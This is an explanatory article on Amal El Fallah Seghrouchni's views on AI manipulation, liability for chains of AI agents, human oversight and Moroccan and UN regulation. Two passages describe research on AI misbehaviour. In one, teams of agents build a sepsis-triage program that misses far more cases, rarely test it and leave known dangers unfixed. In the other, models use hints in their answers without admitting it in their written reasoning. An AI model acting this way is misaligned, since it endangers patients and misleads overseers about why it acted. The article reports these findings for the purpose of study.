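# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni on AI risks, human oversight and regulation

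## Her career and her account of what AI can do to people

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist and former government minister who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and its ethics. She taught at Sorbonne University in Paris, sat on a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science and technology, and ran an international AI centre in Morocco. From October 2024 to October 2026 she was the minister delegate in charge of Morocco's digital transition. Her public statements on AI risk are fairly short, mostly interviews and panel remarks, but in them she takes definite positions on manipulation, responsibility for what autonomous systems do, and regulation.

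### From multi-agent research to government

She studies multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs act together, each using its own information and making its own decisions. She worked at LIP6, one of France's largest computer science laboratories, and was elected general chair of AAMAS 2020, an international conference in the field, according to UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, a profile from her time in office. People who study such systems are used to seeing programs interact to produce outcomes nobody designed, and her later remarks on responsibility start from this idea.

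She came to ethics through UNESCO, which set up its World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) as an advisory body in 1998. In 2021 she was one of the commission's 18 members, when it was working on the ethics of connected devices and of land use. She was also executive president of AI Movement, the International Center for Artificial Intelligence of Morocco, at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University. According to Abu Dhabi University's *H.E. Mrs. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, the centre became a "Category II" centre under her leadership, meaning that it works under UNESCO's auspices, with a focus on Africa.

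King Mohammed VI appointed her to the government on 23 October 2024 to succeed Ghita Mezzour (*Morocco's AI Trailblazer*, Faouzi, 2024). Her task was to make AI central to Morocco's digital and growth strategy, according to *Morocco prepares for future with five-year digital plan* (African Business, 2025).

She held the post for almost exactly two years. Morocco elected a new parliament on 23 September 2026, and the king appointed a new government on 16 October, according to Le 360's *Une équipe élargie, politique, rajeunie et renouvelée*. Hespress' *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that she handed the ministry to Ahmed Rahhou in Rabat on 19 October. He is minister of artificial intelligence, digital transformation and administrative reform, while her title had not mentioned AI. In Le 360's *La victoire de l’IA*, the columnist Karim Boukhari thought the new word order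 was significant, since administrative reform would have come first a few years earlier.

At the handover she listed what she considered the ministry's gains: the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy, a national AI conference, a plan for reforming the administration, and a national AI roadmap meant to move the country from consuming the technology to producing it. Hespress' account focuses on digital sovereignty and better public services and does not mention manipulation, which is normal for a ministerial farewell. Her warnings about AI come from other settings, and for two years she was also the official responsible for spreading the technology.

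### The risks she named, 2021 to 2026

In June 2021 the telecoms consultancy Sofrecom published *Ethics*, a long interview with her. Asked why AI provokes distrust, she answered that AI, unlike quantum science, challenges people "in their most intimate aspects" and can therefore intrude on them. AI systems produce text and speech, recognise faces, argue with users and stir emotions.

Manipulation was her most developed example, and she explained it through the nudge, an idea from behavioural economics. By her definition, a nudge leads a person to a decision "that they mistakenly believe they have freely chosen". The usual meaning is more benign. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book the interview cites, use the word for any arrangement of options that steers people while leaving every option open, such as fruit at eye level in a canteen. Such a nudge can be fully visible. El Fallah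 Seghrouchni is troubled by the false belief, and the rest of her argument about inner harm builds on it, because a person who thinks the choice was free has no reason to complain.

She was briefer on the other dangers. She raised privacy because these systems have access to personal data and may retain all of it. She wanted developers to eradicate every kind of bias, whether cognitive, economic or in the selection of data, a very demanding standard since every dataset reflects somebody's decision about what to collect. She also worried about exclusion, because people without digital tools could face discrimination, and people who have the tools but do not understand them could give consent that is neither free nor informed. She made no forecast about jobs, reporting only that many people expect robots and automation to cause mass unemployment. In the same answer, she praised AI that helps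 to treat autism and supports people with cognitive impairments.

Three years later, about two months before her appointment, she gave a shorter list to the industry magazine IDM. In *Interview with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, she singled out cognitive manipulation among the ethical questions and said that Morocco must avoid any harm to human dignity. She discussed jobs and data protection separately, as fears that keep social acceptance of AI low, so in effect she now treated them as obstacles rather than dangers.

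The IDM interview also includes the example of Tarjwomen, a tool her centre had built so that rural women who cannot read can understand documents. The tool directly addresses the exclusion she had worried about in 2021. But these women cannot check what it tells them against the document, so the people who gain most from it are also the least able to notice if it misleads them. El Fallah Seghrouchni did not make this point, though it fits her concern about consent.

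By July 2026, when she spoke at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, manipulation had become her opening argument. She had earlier worried that AI could steer a consumer's decision, and she now feared that it could change a child's brain. Some of this shift surely reflects the audience. A consultancy had asked her about public distrust, a trade magazine had asked about Moroccan industry, and the Geneva panel was about human rights, "including for children". Still, she raised manipulation on all three occasions, and it is the only risk that became more prominent each time.

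### Harm outside people and harm inside them

She gave her Geneva remarks in French. The English text comes from the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, an automatic transcript of the session that the UN does not treat as an official record. Individual words may be the interpreter's or the software's, but her line of argument is clear enough.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had opened the session by comparing AI with climate change, where powerful players cast doubt on the science and governments lost years. El Fallah Seghrouchni objected to the comparison. She said climate change is exogenous, meaning that it happens in the environment, outside human beings, like much of what governments regulate, whereas psychological manipulation is endogenous. When an algorithm works on a child's psychology, the effect is inside the child, where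 nobody can measure or even perceive it, so existing rights and legal mechanisms have trouble addressing it. She described the problem as "how to audit our neurons", or how people could find out that their brains have changed.

The argument combines two separate difficulties. The victim may not know that anything has happened, and everybody else may have no tool to detect it.

The victim's difficulty is real. Another speaker on the panel, a judge of the Dominican Republic's Supreme Court, said that the true test of governance comes when a person considers that an AI system has violated their rights. But courts mostly wait for someone to bring a case, and if part of the harm is that the victim doesn't notice it, that moment never comes and no case is brought. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi, added that people who do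 notice have to prove the harm without access to the model or to information about how it affected them.

As a remedy, El Fallah Seghrouchni pointed to Chile and to cognitive rights, proposed rights that would protect a person's mind from manipulation or intrusion. She has used this example for years. In the Sofrecom interview, she described a draft constitutional amendment, which the Chilean Congress presented in October 2020, that defined mental identity as something to protect from manipulation. She called it a world first. In Geneva, she again called the initiative visionary and said that people must now defend these rights, though she admitted that they raise many questions.

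Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. The Supreme Court applied the clause in August 2023, when it ordered Emotiv, which makes a headset that records electrical signals from the brain, to delete the data it held on Guido Girardi. Girardi, a former senator who had championed the reform, had bought one of the headsets.

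This precedent is narrower than her use of it. Girardi's case concerned information that a device had recorded from a man's brain. El Fallah Seghrouchni is worried about how feeds and chatbots influence people, which involves no sensor and leaves no brain recording for a court to order deleted. The words on mental integrity might cover such influence, but a claimant who relied on them would still have to show that an algorithm had changed someone's mind, which she says nobody can do.

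### Whether anyone can measure inner harm

The contrast with climate change is weaker than it looks. Nobody perceives a rise in the planet's average temperature either. Scientists established it by pooling measurements from many places over many years, and they attribute a particular heatwave to warming only in terms of probability. Air pollution is even closer to her case, because smoke from outside the body damages the lungs, and researchers found much of that damage by comparing populations. Whether a harm is inside or outside the body seems to matter less than whether someone can compare people who were exposed to it with people who were not.

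The comparison is, if anything, easier to set up for manipulation by software, because a company can show different versions of a product to different users. Suppose a company randomly assigns 10,000 users to two versions of a shopping assistant, half to one with a feature that critics call manipulative and half to one without it. An extended warranty is bought by 40% of users without the feature and 46% of users with it. Chance alone would typically move the gap by about one percentage point, so six points is strong evidence that the feature changed what people did, producing roughly 300 extra purchases. Those buyers may all sincerely believe that they chose freely, but this would not affect the measurement, which does not depend on asking them.

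So the claim that nobody can measure such effects is too strong. Kakkar came close to saying this in Geneva when she said that some harms will become visible only through society-level monitoring. She meant this as a challenge for justice systems, but such monitoring is also a way to measure these effects.

The same numbers support part of El Fallah Seghrouchni's position. In the group with the feature, 2,300 people bought the warranty, and about 2,000 of them would have bought it anyway. If one buyer sues, the chance that the feature caused that purchase is about 300 in 2,300, or 13%, assuming that the feature put nobody off buying. A court that asks whether the feature more likely than not caused the loss would have to reject the claim. It would have to reject all 2,300 claims for the same reason, although some 300 of them would be justified. Statistics of this kind are enough to win an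 individual case only when the exposure at least doubles the rate of harm. A regulator, however, can forbid the feature because of its average effect. Her argument therefore holds against remedies that depend on individual victims, but much less against rules that bind the product. One way to narrow this gap is Kakkar's suggestion that courts might shift the burden of proof, so that companies have to demonstrate the absence of harm.

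An experiment can show that behaviour changed, but not whether the change was manipulation, because a clear and honest explanation of the warranty might also have raised sales. To judge that, someone has to look at how the feature works and whether it depends on people not understanding it. The effect she fears most, a slow change in how a child thinks and feels, is much harder to test than a change in sales. It may take years to appear, and researchers cannot ethically assign children to a product they expect to harm them. They are left with surveys and comparisons between children who differ in many other ways.

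### What the UN's scientific panel found

Some of the evidence on harm to children came from the same session. The day before, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had presented its preliminary report, which the UN General Assembly had mandated. Sonia Livingstone, a panel member and specialist in children's rights, summarised it in the session. She said that in many settings, including homes, schools and workplaces, the evidence that AI contributes to human rights violations is currently much more compelling than the evidence that it benefits human rights, but that AI's promise remains substantial in specialist fields. Johnson's UN news report, *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*, left out the point about specialist fields and the words "in many settings", which makes the finding sound more sweeping than it was.

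The panel distinguished direct harms, which are the easiest to document, from risks that come from uneven capacity between countries, from missing out on the benefits of AI, and from deploying it without safeguards based on rights. Livingstone's figures on children mostly belong to the direct kind:

- In 11 countries of the Global South, as many as one child in each classroom said that someone had created a sexual deepfake of them with AI.
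- The US tip line for child sexual exploitation is receiving exponentially more reports of abuse images made with AI, and some training datasets contain child sexual abuse material.
- In a national US survey, one in three children had discussed important and serious emotional matters with an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner.
- Tests of 32 AI models for child safety found consistent failures, even under conditions meant to resemble use by children.

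These are grave findings, but few of them concern the harm that El Fallah Seghrouchni described. A child who discovers a deepfake of herself knows that something has happened. The injury is psychological, but its cause is visible, and police and courts can in principle deal with it. Livingstone complained that the law often fails to recognise the violation in such cases and that children have no access to a remedy. Those are failures of legislation and enforcement more than of perception. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, also told the session that 41% of the women who responded to its research censor themselves on social media to avoid abuse. This is a change in how people think and act, but the women were aware of it and could report it to researchers.

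The figure on AI companions comes closest to showing inner harm, but it measures only exposure. Confiding in a chatbot may comfort one child and make another dependent, and the survey figure doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. The panel reported adverse effects on emotional attachment and mental health, and the use of AI to "create and amplify persuasion and deceit", but Livingstone did not quantify these effects in the session. The evidence she presented makes a strong case for widespread harm to children, while widespread manipulation that children cannot notice is plausible but much less well documented.

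The testers of the 32 models examined products rather than children, and recorded how each product responded under conditions like those in which a child would use it. Their work suggests that a regulator could leave the question about neurons unsettled and act on evidence that a product behaves in ways likely to harm the children who use it, without proof that a given brain had changed. Kakkar similarly argued for attention to design before release, certification, and monitoring afterwards. El Fallah Seghrouchni herself turned from the brain to the machine in the second half of her answer, saying that regulators would have to open the "black boxes" of AI and that very few lawyers or sociologists are able to. Testing from the outside is less demanding. It can catch a chatbot that gives a child sexual or violent replies within a few exchanges, but it would probably miss one whose influence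 builds up over months of conversation.

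## Who answers when AI agents cause harm

El Fallah Seghrouchni also spoke in Geneva about harm caused by several machines working together, and who should answer for it. David Lametti, the former Canadian justice minister who moderated the panel, had observed that civil liability is about human responsibility and asked what happens when a machine makes the decision. He gave each speaker a couple of minutes, and later about thirty seconds more. Her argument and proposals all come from those two short answers, so she left much unsaid.

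### Why fault is hard to find

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, answer for it and repair the harm. According to the United Nations transcript, El Fallah Seghrouchni said that accountability requires people to work out the causes and effects in an AI system, and that the field is very far from being able to do this. Lawyers and sociologists struggle to understand large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, and she said that even AI researchers sometimes lack the tools to understand them.

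To convey the difficulty, she said that the models on the market have between 175 and 180 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The UN's edited account of the session (2026) gives "around 180 billion". The figure is her own illustration and not a guide to the size of models in 2026. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and some open models reached a trillion in 2025. Her argument doesn't depend on the number, because even a model with a few billion parameters is opaque, and no single parameter stands for a reason that a court could examine.

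AI agents make it harder to establish who is responsible for harm. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and chooses its own actions along the way. An agentic system consists of one or more agents, which often pass results to one another. El Fallah Seghrouchni called accountability in such systems "probably the most significant legal challenge this decade". Each agent is autonomous and no human makes the final decision, so nobody knows which agent was at fault or how to divide responsibility among them. She compared this to a job that three people share. If the result is bad, someone has to work out what each person did and when the mistake happened.

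Sasha Luccioni, a researcher on the same panel who measures AI's environmental footprint, said she used to study models that she could probe directly. Developers then added filters and other components around the models, and agents now add more. As a result, she said, nobody knows where a failure began. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply that term to agentic AI in high-stakes uses.

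Morocco's official portal gives a more careful version of her claim, that no *single* human stands *directly* behind the final decision. This version is easier to defend, because people still choose the task, the model and the eligibility rules, and decide how many errors to tolerate and whether a case goes out unchecked. Salvaggio (2026) makes this point against the UN's scientific panel in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He quotes approvingly a line in the panel's report that traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", but objects that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models. Sima Bahous of UN Women told the session that technology companies cannot hide behind the complexity of their systems, and that responsibility must extend from those who design the underlying models to those who build them into products.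 If they are right, the fault in an agentic system usually lies with people in several organisations who made earlier decisions about it, and the hard part is proving which of them is responsible.

Accountability also probably does not always require tracing causes. An employer answers for an employee's negligence without anyone having to explain how the employee's brain produced it. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody has found which production step caused the defect. So an organisation can answer for harm and repair it with a fairly limited explanation of its cause, as long as the law specifies in advance who pays.

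Still, somebody has to show that the AI system contributed to the harm, and several companies may need to share the cost. Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran experiments on how people assign blame in chains of events that involve AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, they treat identifying the cause as a critical first step towards liability. Insurance could in principle pay victims while the companies argue, but a legal scholar told EDHEC, a French business school, in an interview that insurers are failing to develop a model for AI.

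### Unfolding and the causal graph

El Fallah Seghrouchni proposes addressing the tracing problem with a method she calls unfolding, which would reconstruct step by step how a chain of agents reached a result. She did not define it in detail, but she said it should produce a "non-deterministic causal graph". A causal graph is a diagram of steps or events, with arrows showing which can cause which. It is non-deterministic if one step can have several outcomes, which suits language models because they often give different answers to the same input.

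A hypothetical benefits office uses three agents. The first extracts the facts from an applicant's file, the second uses them to judge whether the applicant is eligible, and the third issues the refusal. The graph branches at the reading step because the first agent may record the right income, misread it or skip a page. Each branch leads to a judgment that could go either way, and then to a letter.

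At each step, an investigator would ask which rights apply. Reading the file involves privacy and the accuracy of personal data, judging eligibility involves equal treatment, and a refusal should come with reasons and a chance to appeal. El Fallah Seghrouchni expected the exercise to show where these rights leave gaps, since harm can arise there. In the invented office, the gap might be at the handover. Suppose the reading agent condenses a forty-page file into ten lines and drops a note about a disability. The stored file and the refusal letter would both pass inspection, because the file is accurate and the letter gives reasons, but the decision was based on a summary that nobody checked.

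Investigators can also use branching outcomes to test causes. Suppose the reading agent got the income wrong, and the office reruns the case 100 times with the wrong figure and 100 times with the right one. The system refuses 90 times with the wrong figure and 9 times with the right one. The chance that the misreading made the difference is about 81 in 90, or 90%, assuming the correct figure never turns an approval into a refusal. The warranty buyer in the earlier example could show only 13%. The applicant can show more because the office can repeat the decision under both conditions, while nobody can repeat a year of a child's life. But the office must have kept the exact inputs, instructions and model version, because if the supplier has since replaced the model, the rerun tests a different system.

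Tracing what passes between agents is much easier than tracing what happens inside one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents that shared no internal reasoning, so agents learned from one another only through messages or shared files. Another AI model then read every agent's transcript and marked, with quotations as evidence, whether any agent had tested the finished product, noticed a danger or tried to fix it. This is fairly close to unfolding. But the researchers had built the whole system and kept all the records. They also drew their conclusions from comparing many runs, typically about 30 for each model and set-up, whereas a court has to decide a single case.

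An office that buys its three agents from three suppliers would be in a much worse position. Ana Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article on EU law, that the law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to reconstruct it. Even full transcripts have limits, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that shaped its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that models often used the hints without mentioning them. A graph drawn from such records could correctly show what each agent passed on but give the wrong reason for it.

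### Three obligations and 52 million transactions

She ended by calling for three obligations:

- Structured documentation of each chain of agents, recording which agent does what and when.
- An identifiable human in charge of every issue that involves people's rights.
- Redress in good time, at a pace that matches the speed of the AI systems.

She said that an algorithm must therefore never operate autonomously where rights and the law are concerned. She mentioned agents in public services while listing the obligations, and the transcript's punctuation leaves it unclear how many of the obligations she meant to limit to those agents. The limit matters because a bank that uses agents to refuse loans can do as much damage as a ministry. She also spoke of imposing the obligations, which suggests that they would have legal force.

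None of them requires opening the black box, which makes them more practical than her starting premise. A clerk who takes a fresh look at the applicant's file can reverse a wrong refusal without learning which agent made the mistake. The documentation matters more for later applicants, who may otherwise face the same error.

She cited Idarati X.0, a Moroccan platform for administrative services, to show the scale of the problem. According to the transcript, it processes millions of transactions "every day, 52 million", which would be more than one a day for each of the country's roughly 37 million residents. But the official portal lists about 52 million administrative transactions a year for all of Morocco, and *Morocco Advances AI and Digital Partnerships in Geneva* (Manlaykhaaf, 2026) also gives nearly 52 million a year. The daily figure appears to be a slip by her, the interpreter or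 the software.

If the invented benefits office handled 52 million cases a year, and each of its three agents were right 99% of the time with independent errors, all three would be right in about 97% of cases (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). The other 3%, roughly 1.5 million cases a year or 4,200 a day, would contain at least one error. These rates are illustrative and don't describe a real Moroccan system. El Fallah Seghrouchni did not say that AI agents decide the country's 52 million transactions, many of which are presumably simple requests for a document.

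In this example, finding the fault is the more serious of her two difficulties. If the agents err independently, 99% of the faulty cases contain a mistake by exactly one agent, so the office would hardly ever have to divide the fault between agents. This changes if the agents share a weakness, for instance because all three run on the same model and misinterpret the same regulation. In the extreme case, where they always err together, only 1% of cases contain an error, or 520,000 a year, but the errors are harder to notice because the agents' outputs never contradict each other.

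It also shows why she was right to require a human where rights are at stake rather than at every step. If officials spent five minutes on each of the 52 million cases, they would need about 2,700 full-time reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year. If they checked only refusals, and one case in twenty was refused, they would need about 135.

### What the human in charge must be able to do

Volker Türk had set a stricter standard in his opening speech. He said human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, correct or stop an AI system, "cannot be just a rubber stamp". He wanted an identified person with authority, competence, time, independence and the power to alter or stop the system. El Fallah Seghrouchni's obligation, as she stated it, requires only that the person be identifiable and nominally in charge. She may well have meant more, but the two standards as stated differ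 greatly in practice.

From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Researchers and campaigners who examined the system said this was because clerks lacked time, feared their supervisors and believed the process was objective. The first two reasons correspond to Türk's demands for time and independence. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

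A low rate of overrides doesn't prove that the clerks missed errors, since the algorithm could have been right nearly every time. In an experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether reviewers catch an AI system's errors. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. So competence helps, but these specialists still missed many errors with the original image in front of them. An official who sees only an agent's ten-line summary has less to go on. If reviewers in the benefits office saw every case and caught half of the errors,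 more than 700,000 faulty cases a year would still get through.

Naming a person who lacks the means to intervene may even do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. The official in charge of the benefits office could easily end up in this position while the companies that made the agents pay nothing. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially the liability of model developers. Requiring institutions to name a human does little to close those gaps, but it does secure a principle that the Dominican judge on the panel insisted on, that no public institution may justify a decision by saying that the system told it to.

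El Fallah Seghrouchni's demand for fast redress is also in tension with Türk's demand for time. An office that must correct errors as fast as its AI agents produce them will be tempted to let another agent hear the appeals, which would again leave no human reviewing the case. One way to meet both demands could be for an appeal to suspend the refusal automatically, so that the applicant keeps an existing benefit while an official reviews the case properly. This costs money when the refusal was correct, and it doesn't help new applicants unless the office also makes provisional payments.

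### Responsibility inside a team of agents

El Fallah Seghrouchni worried about how to divide responsibility among agents after something has gone wrong. Experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that dividing work among agents can itself cause the failure. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets with these patients, so the agents had to choose between them. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent split it among eight coding agents.

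The teams made more dangerous choices. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability.

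Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix a danger they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although they explained the news results less well.

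Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not reliably close it either. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to about 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable. In a separate set of consulting tasks, an ethics lead with authority over the team and a position outside the normal chain of delegation also helped.

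This is good evidence for settling responsibility in advance, and the features that helped closely resemble Türk's authority, independence and power to alter. But the safety lead was itself an AI agent, and the researchers tested only Claude models. An AI agent cannot owe anyone an explanation or pay compensation, and a human in the same role would read far more slowly. One plausible arrangement is for an AI lead to check the whole chain while a named official answers for the result and can stop it. The study did not test this arrangement, and the official could still trust the lead as uncritically as the radiologists trusted the suggestions they were given.

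### Morocco's own services

As minister, El Fallah Seghrouchni was unusually well placed to test the obligations she had proposed, and her ministry was bringing AI into the administration. In February 2026 she said that Morocco was using AI to support economic planning and public administration (Moho Amer, 2026, *Web Summit Qatar*). 7news reports an agreement with the telecoms company Orange Morocco to test AI tools in government services, healthcare, education and agriculture. In May, the ministry signed agreements that included plans to detect corruption risks with AI (Moho Amer, 2026, *Morocco Signs Three Digital Reform Deals to Modernize Public Services*).

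The corruption project would be a hard test of all three obligations. If the software wrongly flagged an official, they could lose a promotion or a career. To clear their name, they would need a record of how the system reached that result, a person with the power to withdraw the flag, and an answer before the harm occurred.

She was also more optimistic about transparency at home than in Geneva. In May 2026, H24info summarised her as saying that AI can strengthen transparency in public administration. Both views can be true, because a digital service can show citizens where their file is while the reasons for the decision stay hidden in a model. But someone who wants to contest a refusal needs those reasons rather than the file's location.

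Parts of her scheme existed. iAfrica reports that the ministry and Morocco's data protection commission agreed to develop a national platform for responsible AI, with tools meant to protect fundamental rights. A 2020 law on administrative procedures already required public offices to give reasons for refusals and let people appeal, which covers part of the redress she asked for, but not its speed. It is unclear whether Idarati X.0 met the three obligations, or how much of its work AI agents did. To show that it met them, the ministry would have to publish which steps agents carry out, name the officials in charge of them and report how long people wait for a correction. El Fallah Seghrouchni left office about fifteen weeks after the Geneva session, which is very little time to build her scheme into a national administration.

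## Ethical principles and binding law

El Fallah Seghrouchni talked mostly about ethics in 2021, while in Geneva she spoke of imposing her three obligations. Her 2021 list already contained a good deal of law, however, and as minister she worked on ethics and legislation at the same time, so the change in emphasis does not necessarily mean she lost faith in voluntary principles.

### The safeguards of 2021

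When Sofrecom asked her what safeguards AI needed, she listed principles, many of which were already legal duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since 2018, and Morocco's data-protection law (Law 09-08) dates from 2009.

| Safeguard she named | Legal position in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Proportionate data collection, with time limits on use | Duty in the EU and Morocco |
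| Free and informed consent | Duty in both, where consent is the legal ground for using the data |
| Power to revoke consent | Explicit right in the EU; in Morocco, a right to object on legitimate grounds |
| Power to correct or erase one's data | Right in both, with conditions |
| Clear and regular information for everyone | Duty towards the people whose data an organisation holds, not towards the public |
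| Technology suited to users' understanding, and a public debate | Principle only |
| Dignity, and no discrimination against people without digital tools | General human rights law, with no specific duty on AI developers |
| Removal of every kind of bias | Principle only, though discrimination law forbids some of its effects |

The data-protection duties cover AI too. Omar Seghrouchni, who chairs Morocco's data protection commission, the CNDP, explains in TelQuel Impact's *Comment le Maroc veut bâtir sa confiance numérique* (2025) that AI is one form of data processing among others, so law 09-08 applies whenever an AI system handles personal data. Organisations must notify the commission or obtain its authorisation, and violations can lead to administrative sanctions or a referral to prosecutors. (The supplement was a joint production with the commission and El Fallah Seghrouchni's ministry,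 so it is a good source for their positions and a poor one for how well the law works.)

None of the safeguards refers to manipulation, although it was the example of harm that El Fallah Seghrouchni developed most in the same interview. Consenting to the use of one's data is different from consenting to be influenced. A teenager may knowingly let an app store her messages but never learn that it times its replies to keep her talking. The company could manipulate her in this way while meeting every data-protection duty in the table.

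### Trust and the pace of innovation

El Fallah Seghrouchni accepted that efficiency and ethics often conflict. She answered that "we must not open Pandora's box under the pretext of accelerating innovation", and that the real question is what kind of society people want. Her answer puts trust first but doesn't specify how much delay to accept for it.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, went further in Geneva and denied that there is any trade-off. In the United Nations transcript, he says that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety standards. But he opened the same speech by noting that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market. Patients who could have used it earlier are worse off for the delay, even if the delay is justified. El Fallah Seghrouchni is more candid about this.

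By December 2025 she had a partial answer to the problem of speed. In an op-ed for TelQuel Impact, she argued for "responsibility by design", which means settling the principles at the start of a project, as a carmaker decides early whether a vehicle will run on petrol or electricity. She also wrote that nobody builds balconies without railings. Deciding early avoids having to rebuild a finished system, but it helps less when the responsible design is slower to build or less capable, because someone still has to choose between that design and a faster or more capable one.

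### What UNESCO's Recommendation can do

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, five months after the Sofrecom interview. It calls on governments to assess how AI systems affect human rights, protect personal data and ensure that a person or legal entity is always answerable. It rules out using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour. It also encourages research into the long-term psychological effects of AI on children, a subject very close to the worry she raised in Geneva.

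The Recommendation does not bind states as a treaty would. A UNESCO convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it, whereas a recommendation passes by simple majority and is not ratified. Governments must submit it to their national authorities and report periodically on what they have done. If they do nothing, they face criticism at most, and someone harmed by an AI system cannot sue under the Recommendation.

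Her part in the UNESCO Recommendation seems to have been small. COMEST had published a preliminary study of AI ethics in 2019, but UNESCO gave the drafting to a separate group of 24 experts. In the Sofrecom interview, she mentioned the AI text only as a UNESCO document that member states were discussing, and did not claim to have written any of it. Morocco's assessment of its readiness to apply the Recommendation involved 23 ministries and agencies and began under her predecessor, Ghita Mezzour.

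She became an advocate of the text. In 2024 she told IDM that it was one of the most ambitious frameworks in the field and that 193 states had adopted it. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not among them. It had left UNESCO in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

### Are existing rights insufficient?

In Geneva she said that human rights already exist but "seem insufficient" against a technology spreading so fast, and that the real issue is that laws and technology have become decoupled. Other speakers saw the problem differently. Türk said that international human rights law is already a binding framework, and Sima Bahous of UN Women said that the principles are well established but implementation and accountability are missing.

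Jhalak Kakkar, the Indian legal scholar on the panel, took a position between them. She said freedom of expression has always included freedom of thought, but someone now has to work out what that means when AI threatens people's control over their own minds. This seems the most promising of the three views. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which Morocco ratified in 1979, protects freedom of thought and allows no exception even in an emergency. A lawyer could argue that manipulation violates this freedom without waiting for a new cognitive right, but would still lack a rule on which designs count as a violation and an authority to enforce it. El Fallah Seghrouchni is therefore right about procedures, though less clearly right about the rights themselves.

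Moroccan law also already met part of her demand that an algorithm never operate autonomously where rights are concerned. Article 11 of law 09-08 forbids decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing meant to profile a person or assess their personality. This would cover software that refuses a benefit because it rates the applicant as unreliable. It may not cover an AI agent that misreads an income and compares it with a threshold, as in the earlier example of the benefits office. Extending Article 11 to all automated decisions about rights would be a fairly small reform and would give her demand legal force.

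### What she did about it as minister

Her statements between 2024 and 2026 consistently combine ethics with law. In the IDM interview she said that AI use needed regulation and that Morocco must meet international standards, especially to export its products. As minister she announced a plan for an ethical and regulatory framework that included a law on digital services and a national AI roadmap, according to Morocco World News.

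Her main legislative project was Digital X.0, a draft framework law on AI, data and digital identity. In November 2025 it was under review at the General Secretariat of the Government, according to Njoya's *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and Digital Identity* (2025). It was then to go to parliament, according to Biometric Update's *Morocco prepares new legislation to accelerate digital transformation*. CADE's *Morocco introduces Digital X.0 law to drive AI governance and digital sovereignty* describes the bill as Morocco's first attempt to build AI governance into national policy, with ethical and accountability principles for algorithms in public administration and private companies.

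A framework law typically sets objectives and leaves the details to later legislation. Digital X.0 would therefore have given principles legal status, though it is unclear how many of them a citizen could have enforced in court.

Her op-ed shows why it is difficult to turn principles into law. She wrote that algorithms must be transparent, meaning readable, understandable and "completely explainable". In the same article, she promotes a national platform built on a large language model, which she said in Geneva even researchers may be unable to explain. Complete explainability does no harm as a principle, but a law requiring it would forbid the platform. Legislators would have to specify how much explanation is enough, and for which decisions. The documentation she asked for in Geneva is a much more workable standard, because an inspector can check whether it exists.

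Some of this work went ahead without a new law. In February 2026 her ministry's Idarati X.0 project committed to building in privacy and security from the start, according to CNDP's *Méta-application IDARATI adossé à un wallet national au service du citoyen* (2026).

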